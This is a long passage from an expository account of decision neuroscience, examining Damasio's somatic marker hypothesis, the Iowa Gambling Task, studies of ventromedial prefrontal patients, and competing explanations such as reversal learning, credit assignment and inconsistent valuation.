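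Damasio's group had anticipated this complaint by 1991. They replied that the system is ancient and has proved very effective. Brains used bodily states to steer animals away from danger long before humans made social and abstract decisions, and evolution may have reused the same machinery for those decisions. Evolution often preserves roundabout arrangements, so inefficiency alone can't refute Damasio's hypothesis. But this account of the system's origins doesn't show that human decisions still depend on bodily states.

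Choosing well under uncertainty does not require the body in principle, either. Reinforcement learning algorithms, which estimate each option's value from past rewards, can solve problems much like the gambling task. Dunn and colleagues note that in 2005 the Iowa group itself used such an algorithm to model the task without mentioning somatic markers. A defender could say that the algorithm merely describes what markers compute, but then markers would not have to involve the body.

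Rolls and Damasio would both expect vmPFC patients to make bad choices and to sweat less at disturbing pictures. Damasio thinks the missing bodily signal causes the bad choices, while Rolls thinks damage to the brain's estimate of value causes both the bad choices and the reduced sweating. The picture study can't distinguish between these explanations, but changing the feedback from the body while leaving the vmPFC alone might.

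### Patients whose bodies send less feedback

Most researchers who tested the body's role used the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which the decks that pay more per card lose money over time. If markers have to pass through the body, people whose brains receive less information from it should choose those decks more often, as patients with vmPFC damage do. *Emotion, decision making and the orbitofrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and Damasio, 2000) explicitly includes the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord in the system that supports decisions.

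Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, tested people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age and damages the nerves through which the brain automatically controls organs such as the heart. The patients played the card game as well as healthy people did, and they performed normally on tests of recognising facial expressions and understanding other people's thoughts. They scored worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which Heims and colleagues think may be more sensitive to how strongly people feel. Bodily feedback may therefore contribute to feeling even if good decisions don't depend on it.

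Dunn and colleagues report that the six patients chose from the good decks more often than the healthy group. A study this small can easily miss a deficit, but its size doesn't explain why the patients did significantly better. Heims and colleagues note that the patients still had sensation from their muscles, so they had not lost all bodily feedback.

People with spinal cord injuries lose a different part of it. North and O'Carroll (2001) studied patients with injuries at the level of the sixth neck vertebra, which cut off most sensation from the body below. They, too, did as well as healthy people on the card game. Signals could still reach their brains through hormones and through nerves that bypass the spinal cord, including those from the face. North and O'Carroll suggested these might be the more important routes. The patients had also lived with their injuries for a long time and may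 have learned to rely on the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues point out that patients tested soon after injury might have shown a deficit.

The evidence that the face is essential is weak. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* describes normal emotional experience in a patient whose face was paralysed by a nerve disease, and in people born with facial paralysis. But these reports concern feelings, not decisions. The wider evidence on feelings is mixed. Some people with spinal injuries report weaker emotions than before and others don't, and according to *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, there is generally little evidence that suppressing bodily feedback changes emotion.

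Two results give Damasio weak support. Bechara and colleagues reported in 1998 that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease that reduces sensation from the body, did slightly worse than healthy people on the card game. They published this only as conference abstracts. In 2004, Martin and colleagues tested epilepsy patients who had implants to stimulate the vagus nerve, a major route from the internal organs to the brain. The patients' choices improved over the game when the implant stimulated the nerve without their knowledge and got worse when it didn't, but their overall performance did not differ between the two conditions.

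Experiments with healthy people offer better support for the idea that bodily signals can influence a decision. Dienstbier and colleagues gave students a vitamin pill and told some of them that it would make them feel physically aroused. These students were more likely to cheat than students who expected the pill to calm them, presumably because they blamed the pill for their nerves instead of treating the nerves as a warning. Batson and colleagues gave people false information about their bodily reactions to stories in which either freedom or equality was under threat. When they later made a decision that involved both values, they tended to favour the one they had been led to believe they reacted to more strongly. Both experiments changed what people believed about their bodies. People evidently use such beliefs as evidence when they make decisions, but the experiments don't show that they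 need them to decide.

### The as-if reply and the insula

The as-if loop could explain all the negative results. If the brain can imitate a bodily state, a person with damaged nerves can still have markers. Heims and colleagues suggest that their patients, who fell ill late in life after decades of ordinary experience, may have kept central "as if" representations of bodily states along with their established habits.

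Dunn and colleagues worry that this makes Damasio's account almost impossible to disprove. A researcher would have to block every route from the body and also disable the as-if loop, and no known group of patients meets both conditions. People with pure autonomic failure may come closest. Brain scans of 15 patients with the disease showed less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate, which help represent the state of the body. If the as-if loop depends on these areas, the disease affects both loops to some extent. Yet the patients tested on the card game did well.

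A rule about when people use each loop would make the account easier to test. In 2004, Bechara proposed that the body loop operates when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. Dunn and colleagues object that nobody has explained why. The rule also creates a problem for Damasio. The card game is uncertain by design, so patients with poor bodily feedback should do badly on it, but most don't. Anyone defending the rule would have to argue that these patients' remaining feedback was enough.

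The as-if loop can still be tested to some extent, because it bypasses the body but needs the parts of the brain that represent the body. Severe damage to those parts should disrupt both loops, and so impair a person's choices even if the vmPFC is intact. If it didn't, there would be little reason to call the markers somatic.

The insula is an obvious place to look, but the evidence is divided and much of it isn't about choice. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* recounts Damasio's interview with a patient after a brain infection had completely destroyed the patient's insula on both sides. The patient insisted on having a sense of self. When Damasio suggested that the patient's mind might belong to somebody else, the patient asked when the brain transplant had taken place. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and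 colleagues (2015) found that a person with damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides was still emotionally aware of pain.

So a person can have feelings without an intact insula. But Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2015), in *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*, linked insular damage to reduced sensitivity to other people's emotions, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about what such damage does. Pain is also a poor test of the as-if loop, because it starts with a stimulus to the body, while a marker has to arise from the thought of something that hasn't happened yet.

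Bechara and others in Damasio's group reported in a 1997 conference abstract that 12 patients with damage to the right insula and nearby somatosensory cortex preferred the losing decks in the card game. Six patients with similar damage on the left did not show the same impairment. Damasio's account requires this result, at least for the right side of the brain, and Rolls's direct route gives no obvious reason to expect it. But large right-sided injuries often disturb attention too, and a player who loses track of the losses will also choose badly. A stronger test would match the patients for attention and ask them, as they played, which decks they thought were losing money.

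## The Iowa Gambling Task and patients who know which decks are bad

In 1997 Damasio's group asked patients with vmPFC damage what they had worked out about the decks. Some correctly said which decks were losing them money but kept choosing those decks. This resembles EVR's life on a small scale, and the experiment also tested what the patients knew. It is some of the most direct evidence that a person can know the consequences of a choice without being moved by them. But it comes from only a few patients, and critics have disputed much of what the group concluded about the healthy players.

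### Four decks and a loan of play money

No existing test could detect EVR's problem, so Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) introduced a new one in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*. The player gets four decks that look the same and a loan of $2,000 in play money. He turns over one card at a time and tries to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty, but he learns the amounts only after turning the card. He may switch decks whenever he likes, and he doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards.

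| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Won | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B therefore cost the player an average of $25 per card, and C and D bring in $25, but this takes a while to find out. According to the card-by-card schedule in Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, the first penalty in deck B comes on the ninth card. After eight cards from that deck, a player is $800 ahead, twice the gain from eight cards of deck D. Even deck A, which has penalties from the third card on, doesn't leave the player with an overall loss until the tenth. The bad decks therefore look better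 at first, and according to one rival explanation, the patients simply fail to give up their early preference for them.

Players can't realistically keep track of how much each deck has earned or lost. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they couldn't calculate the totals. Players have to rely on a rough estimate, as people do when they choose a business partner. EVR had done well on tests in which an examiner described the problem to him, but in the card game he had to discover the consequences himself and then act on them.

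### How EVR and six other patients played

The 1994 study compared 44 healthy people, aged 20 to 79, with EVR and six patients like him. It also included nine patients with damage elsewhere, in the occipital, temporal or dorsolateral frontal cortex, several of whom had poor memory.

Healthy players tried every deck, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D, returning only occasionally. EVR began the same way and took several cards from C and D, but then went back to A and B more often and more systematically. The other six patients played much as he did. The nine patients with damage elsewhere played like healthy people, so brain damage in general does not explain the result.

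Other researchers later weakened this last comparison by finding that patients with dorsolateral damage also do badly at the game. The Iowa group accepted this and attributed it to poor working memory and other cognitive problems. Because a low score can have several causes, it does not by itself show that the player has trouble with valuation.

The researchers also chose the six patients partly for their record of abnormal decisions. As with the study of disturbing pictures, the results therefore don't show how people with the same damage but sound judgement would have done.

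EVR repeated the game a month later, again 24 hours after that, and once more six months later. His performance didn't change, and other patients didn't improve either, but five healthy people who repeated the game did. EVR's memory was normal, so he presumably remembered that the game had gone badly before.

After a heavy loss, the patients avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, but they went back to it sooner. Bechara and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, a variant of the game in which the penalties came first and the rewards later. In that version, the patients seemed to respond more to the early penalties. The researchers concluded that these patients were neither insensitive to punishment nor unusually drawn to reward. They seemed to follow whatever was immediate and ignore the future, which the researchers called "myopia".

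Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, object that no outcome in the game is delayed. A card from deck B can lose the player $1,250 immediately, so even someone who cared only about the next card should prefer C or D. The objection holds for a player who already knows the odds, but a player who is still learning them has to combine wins and losses over many cards, and the patients may have given too much weight to the last few. That would be a problem with using past outcomes, and "myopia for the future" would be a misleading name for it.

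The patients' choices alone could not show whether their thoughts of future outcomes faded too quickly or carried no value, the two explanations Damasio had considered for EVR. To test whether these thoughts carried value, the group began measuring the players' skin conductance.

### Asking the players what they knew

Bechara and colleagues recorded skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy people for their 1996 study. For *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group tested ten healthy people and six patients and added questions about the game. The experimenter stopped play after card 20, and after every ten cards from then on. He asked the players to "tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and to say how they felt about it. The researchers used the answers to divide each person's game into periods:

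| Period | What the player can say | When it began, on average, in healthy players |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-punishment | The player has not yet had a loss | First card |
| Pre-hunch | Has no idea what is going on | About card 10 |
| Hunch | Likes or distrusts certain decks, but is guessing | About card 50 |
| Conceptual | Says with certainty which decks are good and bad, and why | About card 80 |

The anticipatory skin conductance response is the rise in skin conductance during the five seconds before a player picks a card. Both patients and healthy players responded after a card won or lost them money, but only the healthy players began to respond before picking, and they responded more strongly before picking from deck A or B. The Iowa group reported that these anticipatory responses and a preference for the good decks began in the pre-hunch period, when the players still said they knew nothing.

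Seven of the ten healthy people reached the conceptual period and kept choosing well. The three who never reached it also chose well and had anticipatory responses. Three of the six patients reached the conceptual period and could say which decks were good and which were bad, but they still chose badly and showed no anticipatory responses.

A patient like this correctly identifies the bad decks, but his judgment doesn't affect which deck he chooses. If his answers are sincere, he has learned to predict what the decks will do and can evaluate them, at least verbally.

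Three patients are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to show how often it follows vmPFC damage or whether patients who understand the game play any better than those who don't. There was probably also little time to observe the three after they understood the decks. If they needed about 80 cards to reach that point, as healthy players did, only about 20 remained.

The patients' knowledge may also have been less stable than the term "conceptual period" implies. When Maia and McClelland repeated the 1997 procedure with students, many of them had the right idea at one pause for questions and had abandoned it by the next. A patient who gave the correct answer at card 80 could have been in doubt again at card 85. Because the money was imitation, a patient who knew that deck B would lose overall might also have chosen it for the excitement of its larger wins. But healthy people tried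 to win even though they played for the same imitation money.

### What healthy players could report

The 1997 study also claimed that healthy people make good choices before they know why. Maia and McClelland suspected that the study's questions had been too vague to bring out what players knew. A player asked for everything he knows may hold back because a suspicion still feels tentative, or because he just wants to get on with the game.

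Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University played the game. Twenty answered the original questions, and the other 20 answered a structured questionnaire at the same points in the game. The questionnaire asked them to rate each deck and explain the rating. They also estimated each deck's average result, its usual win, how many cards in ten would bring a loss, and the average size of those losses. Finally, they named the deck they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game.

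From the separate estimates, Maia and McClelland worked out what each student should expect from a deck:

*expected result = win per card − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss*

For a student who knew deck B perfectly, this would be 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250, or a loss of $25 per card. Students didn't have to do this calculation themselves to get credit for knowing the deck was bad.

The answers put a student at one of three levels. At level 0, the student has no conscious knowledge that favours one of the two best decks. At level 1, she favours one of them but can't describe outcomes that would justify it. At level 2, she can also describe such outcomes. The levels correspond closely to the pre-hunch, hunch and conceptual periods.

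Maia and McClelland also changed which decks count as best. The 1997 study treated every card from A or B as a bad choice. But a student who has won $100 on each of eight cards from deck B, and has not yet seen its penalty, has good reason to take a ninth. Maia and McClelland therefore ranked the decks before each choice by the student's average result from each deck so far, and counted a choice as good if it was from one of the top two.

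At every stop, most of the students knew by every measure that one of the best decks was best. They were more reliable at reporting this than at choosing such a deck. Students who chose well could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. One of the few exceptions was a woman who got the figures wrong but could explain in words what made a deck good or bad. Another student lost $1,250 for the second time on card 30 and seems to have chosen at random from then on, so his occasional good choices were probably luck.

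The students could have learned something from the questionnaire because it made them think about averages, but they don't seem to have learned much. Those who filled it in took an average of 63.6 of their 100 cards from decks C and D, compared with 58.6 for those who heard the original questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 students in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the students did tend to pick a best deck on the card immediately after the questions. But an effect this small can't account for how much they knew.

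Students who were asked the original questions chose well in the hunch and conceptual periods, as in 1997, but showed no preference for the good decks in the pre-hunch period. The Iowa group had reported a preference in that period, but it was small and not statistically significant. So there was never strong evidence that healthy players choose well while they know nothing about the decks.

Maia and McClelland caution that a student who can give the right figures when asked may not have used them to choose, since her choices and her answers could draw independently on the same memories. The game also encourages deliberate reasoning, because players can take their time, the results are plain numbers, and each deck behaves fairly regularly. Maia and McClelland suggest giving players a second task that occupies working memory during the game. If people still chose well, something other than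 conscious reasoning would probably be guiding them.

None of the study's participants had brain damage, so it does not explain the three patients' behaviour. If anything, it suggests that the 1997 study underestimated what the patients knew. They had answered the same vague questions, and some of the other three, who never reached the conceptual period, may have known more than they said. If so, the gap between knowledge and choice affected more than three of the six patients.

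### What the anticipatory response measures

If healthy players know more than the Iowa group thought, that knowledge could explain their anticipatory responses. A player who suspects that deck B is dangerous may get nervous and sweat as she reaches for it. The sweating would then result from what she knows and needn't help her choose.

The skin conductance responses may not even be specific to bad decks. In the original game, decks A and B have a lower average result than C and D, but their results also vary more. In 2002, Tomb and colleagues redesigned the game so that the good decks varied more. According to Maia and McClelland, players clearly preferred the good decks but had stronger responses before choosing them. This suggests that skin conductance reflects how much is at stake on the next card, whether or not the deck is good.

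The Iowa group replied that the skin conductance response could be a warning in the original game and a sign of positive feeling in the new one. That is possible, since skin conductance can't show whether someone feels dread or hope. But some other bodily signal would then have to differ between the two, and Maia and McClelland note that the group had not yet identified one.

Testing whether the response comes before the knowledge requires measuring both in the same players. Fernie and Tunney did this in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity* (2013), asking about knowledge every ten cards while they recorded skin conductance. After about 40 cards, most players knew enough to choose well. Before then, their anticipatory responses did not differ between the good and bad decks. Four years earlier, Guillaume and colleagues had reached a conclusion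 more favourable to Damasio in *Somatic markers and explicit knowledge are both involved in decision-making*. Both studies tested healthy people, so they provide evidence about the order in which knowledge and arousal develop, but very little about what happens when someone has the knowledge without the arousal.

### The exchange of 2005

The Iowa group (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues) answered its critics the following year in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They accepted that healthy players know a good deal about the decks, but denied that this damages Damasio's theory. In his theory, an emotional signal helps a person choose, whether or not they notice the signal and whether or not they know the facts about the decks. On this account, the patients chose badly because they lacked the signal, however much they knew.

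This is consistent with how Damasio had described somatic markers before, but it plays down a claim the group had made prominently. In 1997 it had concluded that in healthy people "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does". By 2005, Bechara and colleagues no longer considered the claim that such biases can work without knowledge central to the theory. If that claim isn't central, how much healthy players know is hardly evidence for or against the theory, and the evidence must come mostly from the patients.

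The group also reasonably asked the critics why patients who knew which decks were bad had no anticipatory responses, if those responses come from conscious knowledge. Maia and McClelland had suggested an answer in their original article. Knowledge may normally drive both the choice and the sweating, and the damage may cut it off from both.

Damasio and his critics disagree less on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that some patients can report which decks are bad and still choose from them, and both can explain this by a broken link between knowledge and choice. Damasio thinks the link is a somatic marker, while for the critics it could be a direct route to action like the one Rolls describes. The patients' behaviour in the game fits either view.

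The Iowa group and its critics disagreed more sharply about the healthy players, who had also known more than they acted on. The Iowa group took this as further proof that knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions, and compared it with economists' finding that people often don't make the rational choice even when they know what it is. The critics answered that a sensible player should sometimes go against her current beliefs, because her estimates are unreliable after only a few cards from each deck. If she always took the deck that looked best so far, she would never find out that another was better. Learning researchers call this the balance between exploration and exploitation.

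Exploration is a convincing explanation for students who occasionally return to a deck they doubt, but it works less well for the three patients. To be classed as reaching the conceptual period, the patients had to be certain which decks were bad, and a player who is certain has little to learn from taking another card from those decks. To extend the explanation to them, the critics would have to show that the patients were less certain than they sounded.

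The Iowa group also argued that anticipatory responses appear too early for conscious knowledge to have caused them. The critics reanalysed their own data and found that, on every measure, at least 80 per cent of students had realised by card 50 that the $50 decks were the good ones. In the 1997 study the hunch period began at about card 50, and the critics saw no statistically significant evidence that players responded more strongly to the bad decks before then. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two studies, but it removes most of the reason to think that the bodily responses came before conscious knowledge.

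### Deck B and the use of the game as a test

Clinicians have used the game as a standard test since 2007, in 13 psychiatric and neurological conditions according to Chiu and colleagues. Clinicians usually want to know whether a person's decisions are abnormal, which assumes that healthy people learn to avoid decks A and B.

Chiu and colleagues doubt this assumption. They reanalysed the students' choices from 2004 and concluded that how often a deck brought a gain mattered most. In decks B and D, nine in ten cards bring a net win, and many healthy players like deck B even though it loses money over time. In a cross-cultural review by Lee and colleagues, 58 of 86 articles fitted this pattern. Chiu and colleagues infer that healthy people may have no farsighted strategy in the game, whether based on emotion or knowledge.

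That goes too far for these students, who on average took around 60 of their 100 cards from the good decks. Still, the usual score adds A to B and C to D, so it doesn't show whether a player is avoiding losing decks or frequent losses. A patient who keeps choosing deck B may have a stronger form of a common preference for rare losses. It is harder to explain in this way why a patient would keep choosing deck A, where every second card brings a penalty. In the 1994 study, which also compared the decks one by one, the patients took more cards than healthy people from both A and B, so a preference for rare losses can't be the whole explanation.

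Healthy people's scores also depend on how the experimenter runs the game. Overman and Pierce (2013), in *Iowa Gambling Task with non-clinical participants*, reviewed conditions that improve these scores and examined the effects of real and virtual cards and of extra trials. They argue that researchers can interpret patients' scores only by comparing them with those of healthy people who played under the best conditions. Poor conditions lower the healthy group's scores towards the patients', so researchers may miss a real deficit.

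It is also hard to check a score by retesting the same person. The healthy people who repeated the game in 1994 improved, presumably because they remembered that some decks were better than others, so their second scores reflect memory as well as judgement. EVR's failure to improve over four games is more informative than any of his single scores, because by the last game he had seen 300 cards and had as much chance as anyone to learn from them.

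## Updating and comparing values after ventromedial damage

Deck B in the Iowa Gambling Task is hard to give up because it pays best at first. After eight cards from each deck, a player is $800 ahead on B, $400 on D, $250 on C and $150 on A. The first penalty on B then leaves him $350 behind on that deck, and he has to abandon it to finish with a profit.

Reversal learning means changing a choice after a previously rewarded option stops being rewarded. A patient who was bad at it could learn at the start what each deck was worth, fail to revise that value when the losses came, and lose money even though he cared about the future as much as anyone. His fault would then lie only in updating values. Valuation also requires storing what an option is worth and comparing it with other options, and brain damage might impair one of these three abilities and spare the others.

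### Unlearning a choice that used to pay

In 2003, Lesley Fellows and the psychologist Martha Farah reported results from a much simpler card game with two decks. One deck won the player money and the other lost it, until the experimenters swapped them without warning. Patients with vmPFC damage found the winning deck about as easily as healthy people did. After the swap they made more mistakes than healthy people or patients with dorsolateral damage, because they kept going back to the deck that used to win.

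The patients had mastered the first half of the game, so a general difficulty in learning from rewards can't explain their performance in the second half. Later work mostly agrees. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviewed group studies of vmPFC damage published since 1990. Patients seem to learn an option's value normally when it always brings the same outcome. The results conflict when the outcome is only probable, and a reliable deficit may require damage on both sides of the brain. But nearly all the reversal studies cited in the review found a deficit.

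Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, then asked whether this problem explains how patients play the Iowa game. Patients with vmPFC damage and patients with dorsolateral damage both did badly at the original version. In another version, they reordered the cards so that decks A and B brought heavy losses almost from the start. The payoffs were the same, but these decks no longer looked good at first. The vmPFC patients now played about as well as healthy people, while the dorsolateral patients still did badly, so the reordering had evidently not made the game easy enough for anyone to pass.

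This result is hard to reconcile with Damasio's account or with the idea that the patients are "myopic". Decks A and B were just as bad in the long run as before, so patients who lacked a warning signal, or who ignored the future, should still have chosen them for the larger payments. A defender of either view could argue that an early penalty replaces the warning, since someone who has just lost $1,250 doesn't need to foresee the loss, but a player who saw only the present should then have drifted back to deck B during the long run of wins that followed.

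The reversal explanation works better for deck B than for deck A. Deck A falls behind both of the good decks by the fifth card, so a player has almost no winning streak to unlearn, yet the patients in the 1994 study overused it too. They may have learned early on that "the $100 decks" were good and treated the two alike, but nobody has shown this.

The bad decks can also look better initially because their penalties are smaller, as in the variant of the game with the penalties first. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a 2025 review, reports that healthy players still moved to the good decks in this variant, while the patients still preferred the bad ones. A failure to revise a first impression can explain that preference, but greed for big payments can't.

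### Does stopping need a feeling?

Bechara and colleagues replied that reversal learning and somatic markers do not conflict. They argued that a person needs an emotional "stop" signal to give up a choice that has been rewarded, so a patient who can't reverse would be another patient without a somatic marker. They also noted that the brain regions involved in reversal are largely the same as those involved in emotion.

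This reply is coherent, but it makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, and a well-understood learning process can reverse a choice without any bodily signal. Learning researchers call the difference between the outcome a person expected and the one he got a *prediction error*. A player who expects to win $100 from a deck B card but has a net loss of $1,150 has an error of −$1,250. Lowering his estimate of the deck in proportion to the error is enough to make him leave it. According to Messimeris and colleagues, dopamine neurons in the midbrain produce such signals, as does the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, to which these neurons project. To show that the stop signal is a somatic marker, the Iowa group would have to measure it in the body at the moment of reversal and show that people without it fail to reverse.

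Their other objections are more damaging. They point out that the card-sorting test also requires people to drop a rule that used to work, and many vmPFC patients, including EVR, do very well at it. So these patients don't have a general inability to change course. They also agree that some patients fail at simple reversal, chiefly those with damage towards the back of the orbital surface, but say that others pass and may still fail the Iowa game. A reversal deficit can't explain why those others fail.

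The vmPFC might be necessary for revising values but not for revising rules, which could answer the objection about card sorting. In that test the examiner says "correct" or "incorrect" about a rule, and the colours and shapes never become more or less valuable. In the two-deck game the patient has to change what an object is worth to him. The three patients who could say which decks were bad fit this suggestion, since they had revised what they said about the decks but not what they chose. But then "updating" covers two processes, and the account needs to explain why correcting a belief doesn't correct the value.

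The dispute was partly about method. Fellows (2010), in *Damaged Self, Damaged Control*, argues that researchers can understand self-control in terms of simpler component processes. The Iowa group complained that this approach had not explained patients who pass every test of a component and still decide badly. They were more hopeful about using mathematical models to extract the components from the complicated game itself.

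### How much the last card counts

One such model has three components, which Yechiam (2016), in *Using Cognitive Models to Map Relations between Neuropsychological Disorders and Human Decision*, describes as the relative impact of rewards and punishments, the rate of learning, and the consistency between what a player has learned and how he responds. In its standard form, the player keeps an estimate of each deck and revises it whenever he takes a card from that deck:

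*value of the card = (1 − w) × win − w × loss*

*new estimate = old estimate + a × (value of the card − old estimate)*

The number *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily losses count against wins, and *a*, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single card moves the estimate. If *a* is 0.1, a penalty from nine cards earlier in the same deck still counts about two-fifths as much as the latest card, but if *a* is 0.5, it counts only 1/512 as much. Deck B has one penalty in every ten cards, so a player with the higher rate would have almost forgotten each penalty by the time the next one came.

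Julie Stout fitted a model of this kind to the choices of vmPFC patients. According to Bechara and colleagues, she concluded that the patients chose based on the most recent outcome rather than all the outcomes so far. This agrees with the patients' early return to the bad decks in the 1994 experiment. The evidence is thin, because Stout's result appeared only in a short conference abstract.

The model also fits poorly with the two-deck game. When one deck always wins and the other always loses, a player who cares only about the last card has the perfect strategy, because he switches after a single loss. A patient who keeps choosing the old deck after it starts losing is paying too *little* attention to the last card. The model doesn't explain the early return to deck B very well either. In its standard form, the estimate of a deck changes only when the player takes a card from it, so a $1,250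 loss should count just as much for as long as he avoids the deck, and something else must explain why he returns.

The model's third component, how closely a patient's choices follow his estimates, could explain the errors in both tasks. If his choices follow them only loosely, he will return to a deck he rates badly, and he will also make errors after a reversal. The same fault would make him look forgetful in the first task and stubborn in the second.

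### Giving credit to the right choice

A player also has to work out which of his choices caused an outcome, a problem learning researchers call *credit assignment*. Suppose he takes six cards in a row from deck D, tries deck B once and loses $1,250. The loss should lower his estimate of B. If his brain instead attributes the loss to the deck he has mostly been choosing, it will lower his estimate of D. Someone who makes this mistake will have particular trouble when the good and bad options change places.

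Experiments with macaques suggested that credit assignment depends on the lateral OFC, while the medial OFC keeps a decision focused on the relevant options. In *Contrasting Effects of Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Lesions on Credit Assignment*, Noonan, Chau and colleagues looked for the same division in people, using a game with three options whose chances of reward changed. In patients with lateral damage, a reward had less influence than it should have on whether they repeated the choice that earned it. Patients with medial damage connected rewards and choices normally, but they chose more erratically when there was a valuable alternative that should not have affected the decision.

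If this division is right, patients in the older studies may have failed at reversal because of damage to the lateral OFC, since damage that researchers label ventromedial often extends there. The same may have happened in the studies of regret. The Iowa group also remarked that reversal problems occur mainly with damage at the back of the orbital surface, which suggests that only part of the region is responsible.

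Learning the value of objects and learning the value of actions also depend on different brain regions. Camille, Tsuchida and Fellows (2011), in *Double Dissociation of Stimulus-Value and Action-Value Learning in Humans*, had patients learn which object brought a reward in one task and which action did in another. Orbitofrontal damage impaired learning about objects but not actions, while damage to the anterior cingulate and nearby upper inner frontal cortex impaired learning about actions but not objects. Researchers had already found this pattern in monkeys.

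### Which damage spoils the card game

If updating the value of objects is the main problem, orbitofrontal damage should impair performance on the Iowa Gambling Task more reliably than damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. The small group studies have produced conflicting results.

| Study | Patients who did badly at the game | Patients who did normally |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa group, 1998 | Ventromedial | Dorsolateral and upper inner frontal |
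| Manes and colleagues, 2002 | Dorsolateral, dorsomedial, and large frontal lesions | Orbitofrontal only |
| Fellows and Farah, 2005 | Ventromedial, dorsolateral | None of the frontal groups |

The 1998 study tested patients on both the game and working memory. Four of its nine ventromedial patients, those with damage further forward, did badly at the game but had normal working memory. The other five did badly at both. Patients with damage to the right dorsolateral or upper inner frontal cortex had poor working memory but played the game normally. The Iowa group took this as a double dissociation between deciding and holding information in mind. Damasio had earlier worried that EVR's thoughts might have faded too quickly for him to choose. The study bears on that worry because at least some patients with his kind of damage do badly at the game despite normal working memory.

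In *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex*, Manes and colleagues (2002) found nearly the reverse. Patients whose damage was confined to the orbitofrontal cortex performed as well as healthy people on the Iowa game and two other decision tasks, though they showed some signs of deliberating for longer. Patients with dorsolateral or dorsomedial damage failed the Iowa game and also had trouble with planning. Only patients with large frontal lesions made risky decisions. The researchers suggest that differences in lesion size and side may explain why their orbitofrontal patients did so much better than the Iowa group's. They also propose that sensible decisions require the lower and upper parts of the frontal lobes to work together.

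The best attempt to settle the matter is *Lesion mapping of cognitive control and value-based decision making* (Gläscher, Adolphs and colleagues, 2012), the study mentioned at the start of this account, which included 344 patients, 165 of them with frontal damage. The researchers corrected the scores for differences in verbal ability, spatial ability and memory, to reduce the effect of losses caused only by forgetting the cards. Poor play was still associated with vmPFC damage, mainly on the left, and with damage to the anterior cingulate and to parts of the right frontal lobe near its tip. The areas that mattered for the game hardly overlapped with those that mattered for card sorting and three other tests of mental control. This supports the idea that revising a rule and revising a value depend on different brain areas.

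The study is less useful for predicting how a particular patient will play. Patients tended to score worse the more of the vmPFC their lesion covered, but the correlation was only −0.37, so lesion size within the region accounts for about a seventh of the variation between patients. Damage on the left was associated with poor play in both men and women, but damage on the right only in men. Small studies with different mixes of sex and lesion side could therefore easily have reached opposite conclusions.

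### Choices with nothing to learn

The Iowa game can't separate updating from comparing, because a player does both on every card. But EVR also had trouble with choices that required no learning. He could take hours to decide where to have dinner, even though he presumably knew what he thought of the food. He went over each restaurant's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, and drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide.

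Fellows and Farah tested simple preferences in 2007 by showing people two things at a time and asking which they liked better. The questions had no right answers, but a person's answers could still be inconsistent with one another. The study compared 21 patients with frontal damage with 19 healthy people. Those with vmPFC damage were significantly less consistent, while those whose frontal damage had spared the vmPFC performed normally. Trouble with uncertainty or changing payoffs can't explain this result, because the task involved neither. Henri-Bhargava (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, likewise found that patients with vmPFC damage made less accurate preference judgments without taking longer over them.

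Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) used a stricter test from economics in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*. Suppose a shopper buys two chocolate bars and one carton of juice when she could have afforded one bar and three cartons. On another day, at different prices, she buys one bar and three cartons although the first basket would have cost less. A shopper with fixed tastes who wanted the best basket for her money would not make both choices. People with vmPFC damage made more such conflicting pairs of choices than healthy people did.

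These results seemed to show that such patients don't choose by value. Alternatively, they may have values that fluctuate. The two possibilities differ over a property of choices called *transitivity*. If someone prefers an Italian restaurant to a Thai one, and the Thai one to a Greek one, they should prefer the Italian to the Greek. If they pick the Greek, their choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the three restaurants can explain them.

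A cycle can also arise by chance. Imagine a man who ranks the restaurants Italian, Thai, Greek on 70 per cent of occasions and Greek, Thai, Italian on the other 30 per cent. Each ranking is consistent, but if someone asks him about each pair once, on separate occasions, there is about a one in five chance that his three answers will form a cycle. Earlier researchers counted cycles, so they couldn't tell this man from one who reliably prefers Italian to Thai, Thai to Greek, and Greek to Italian.

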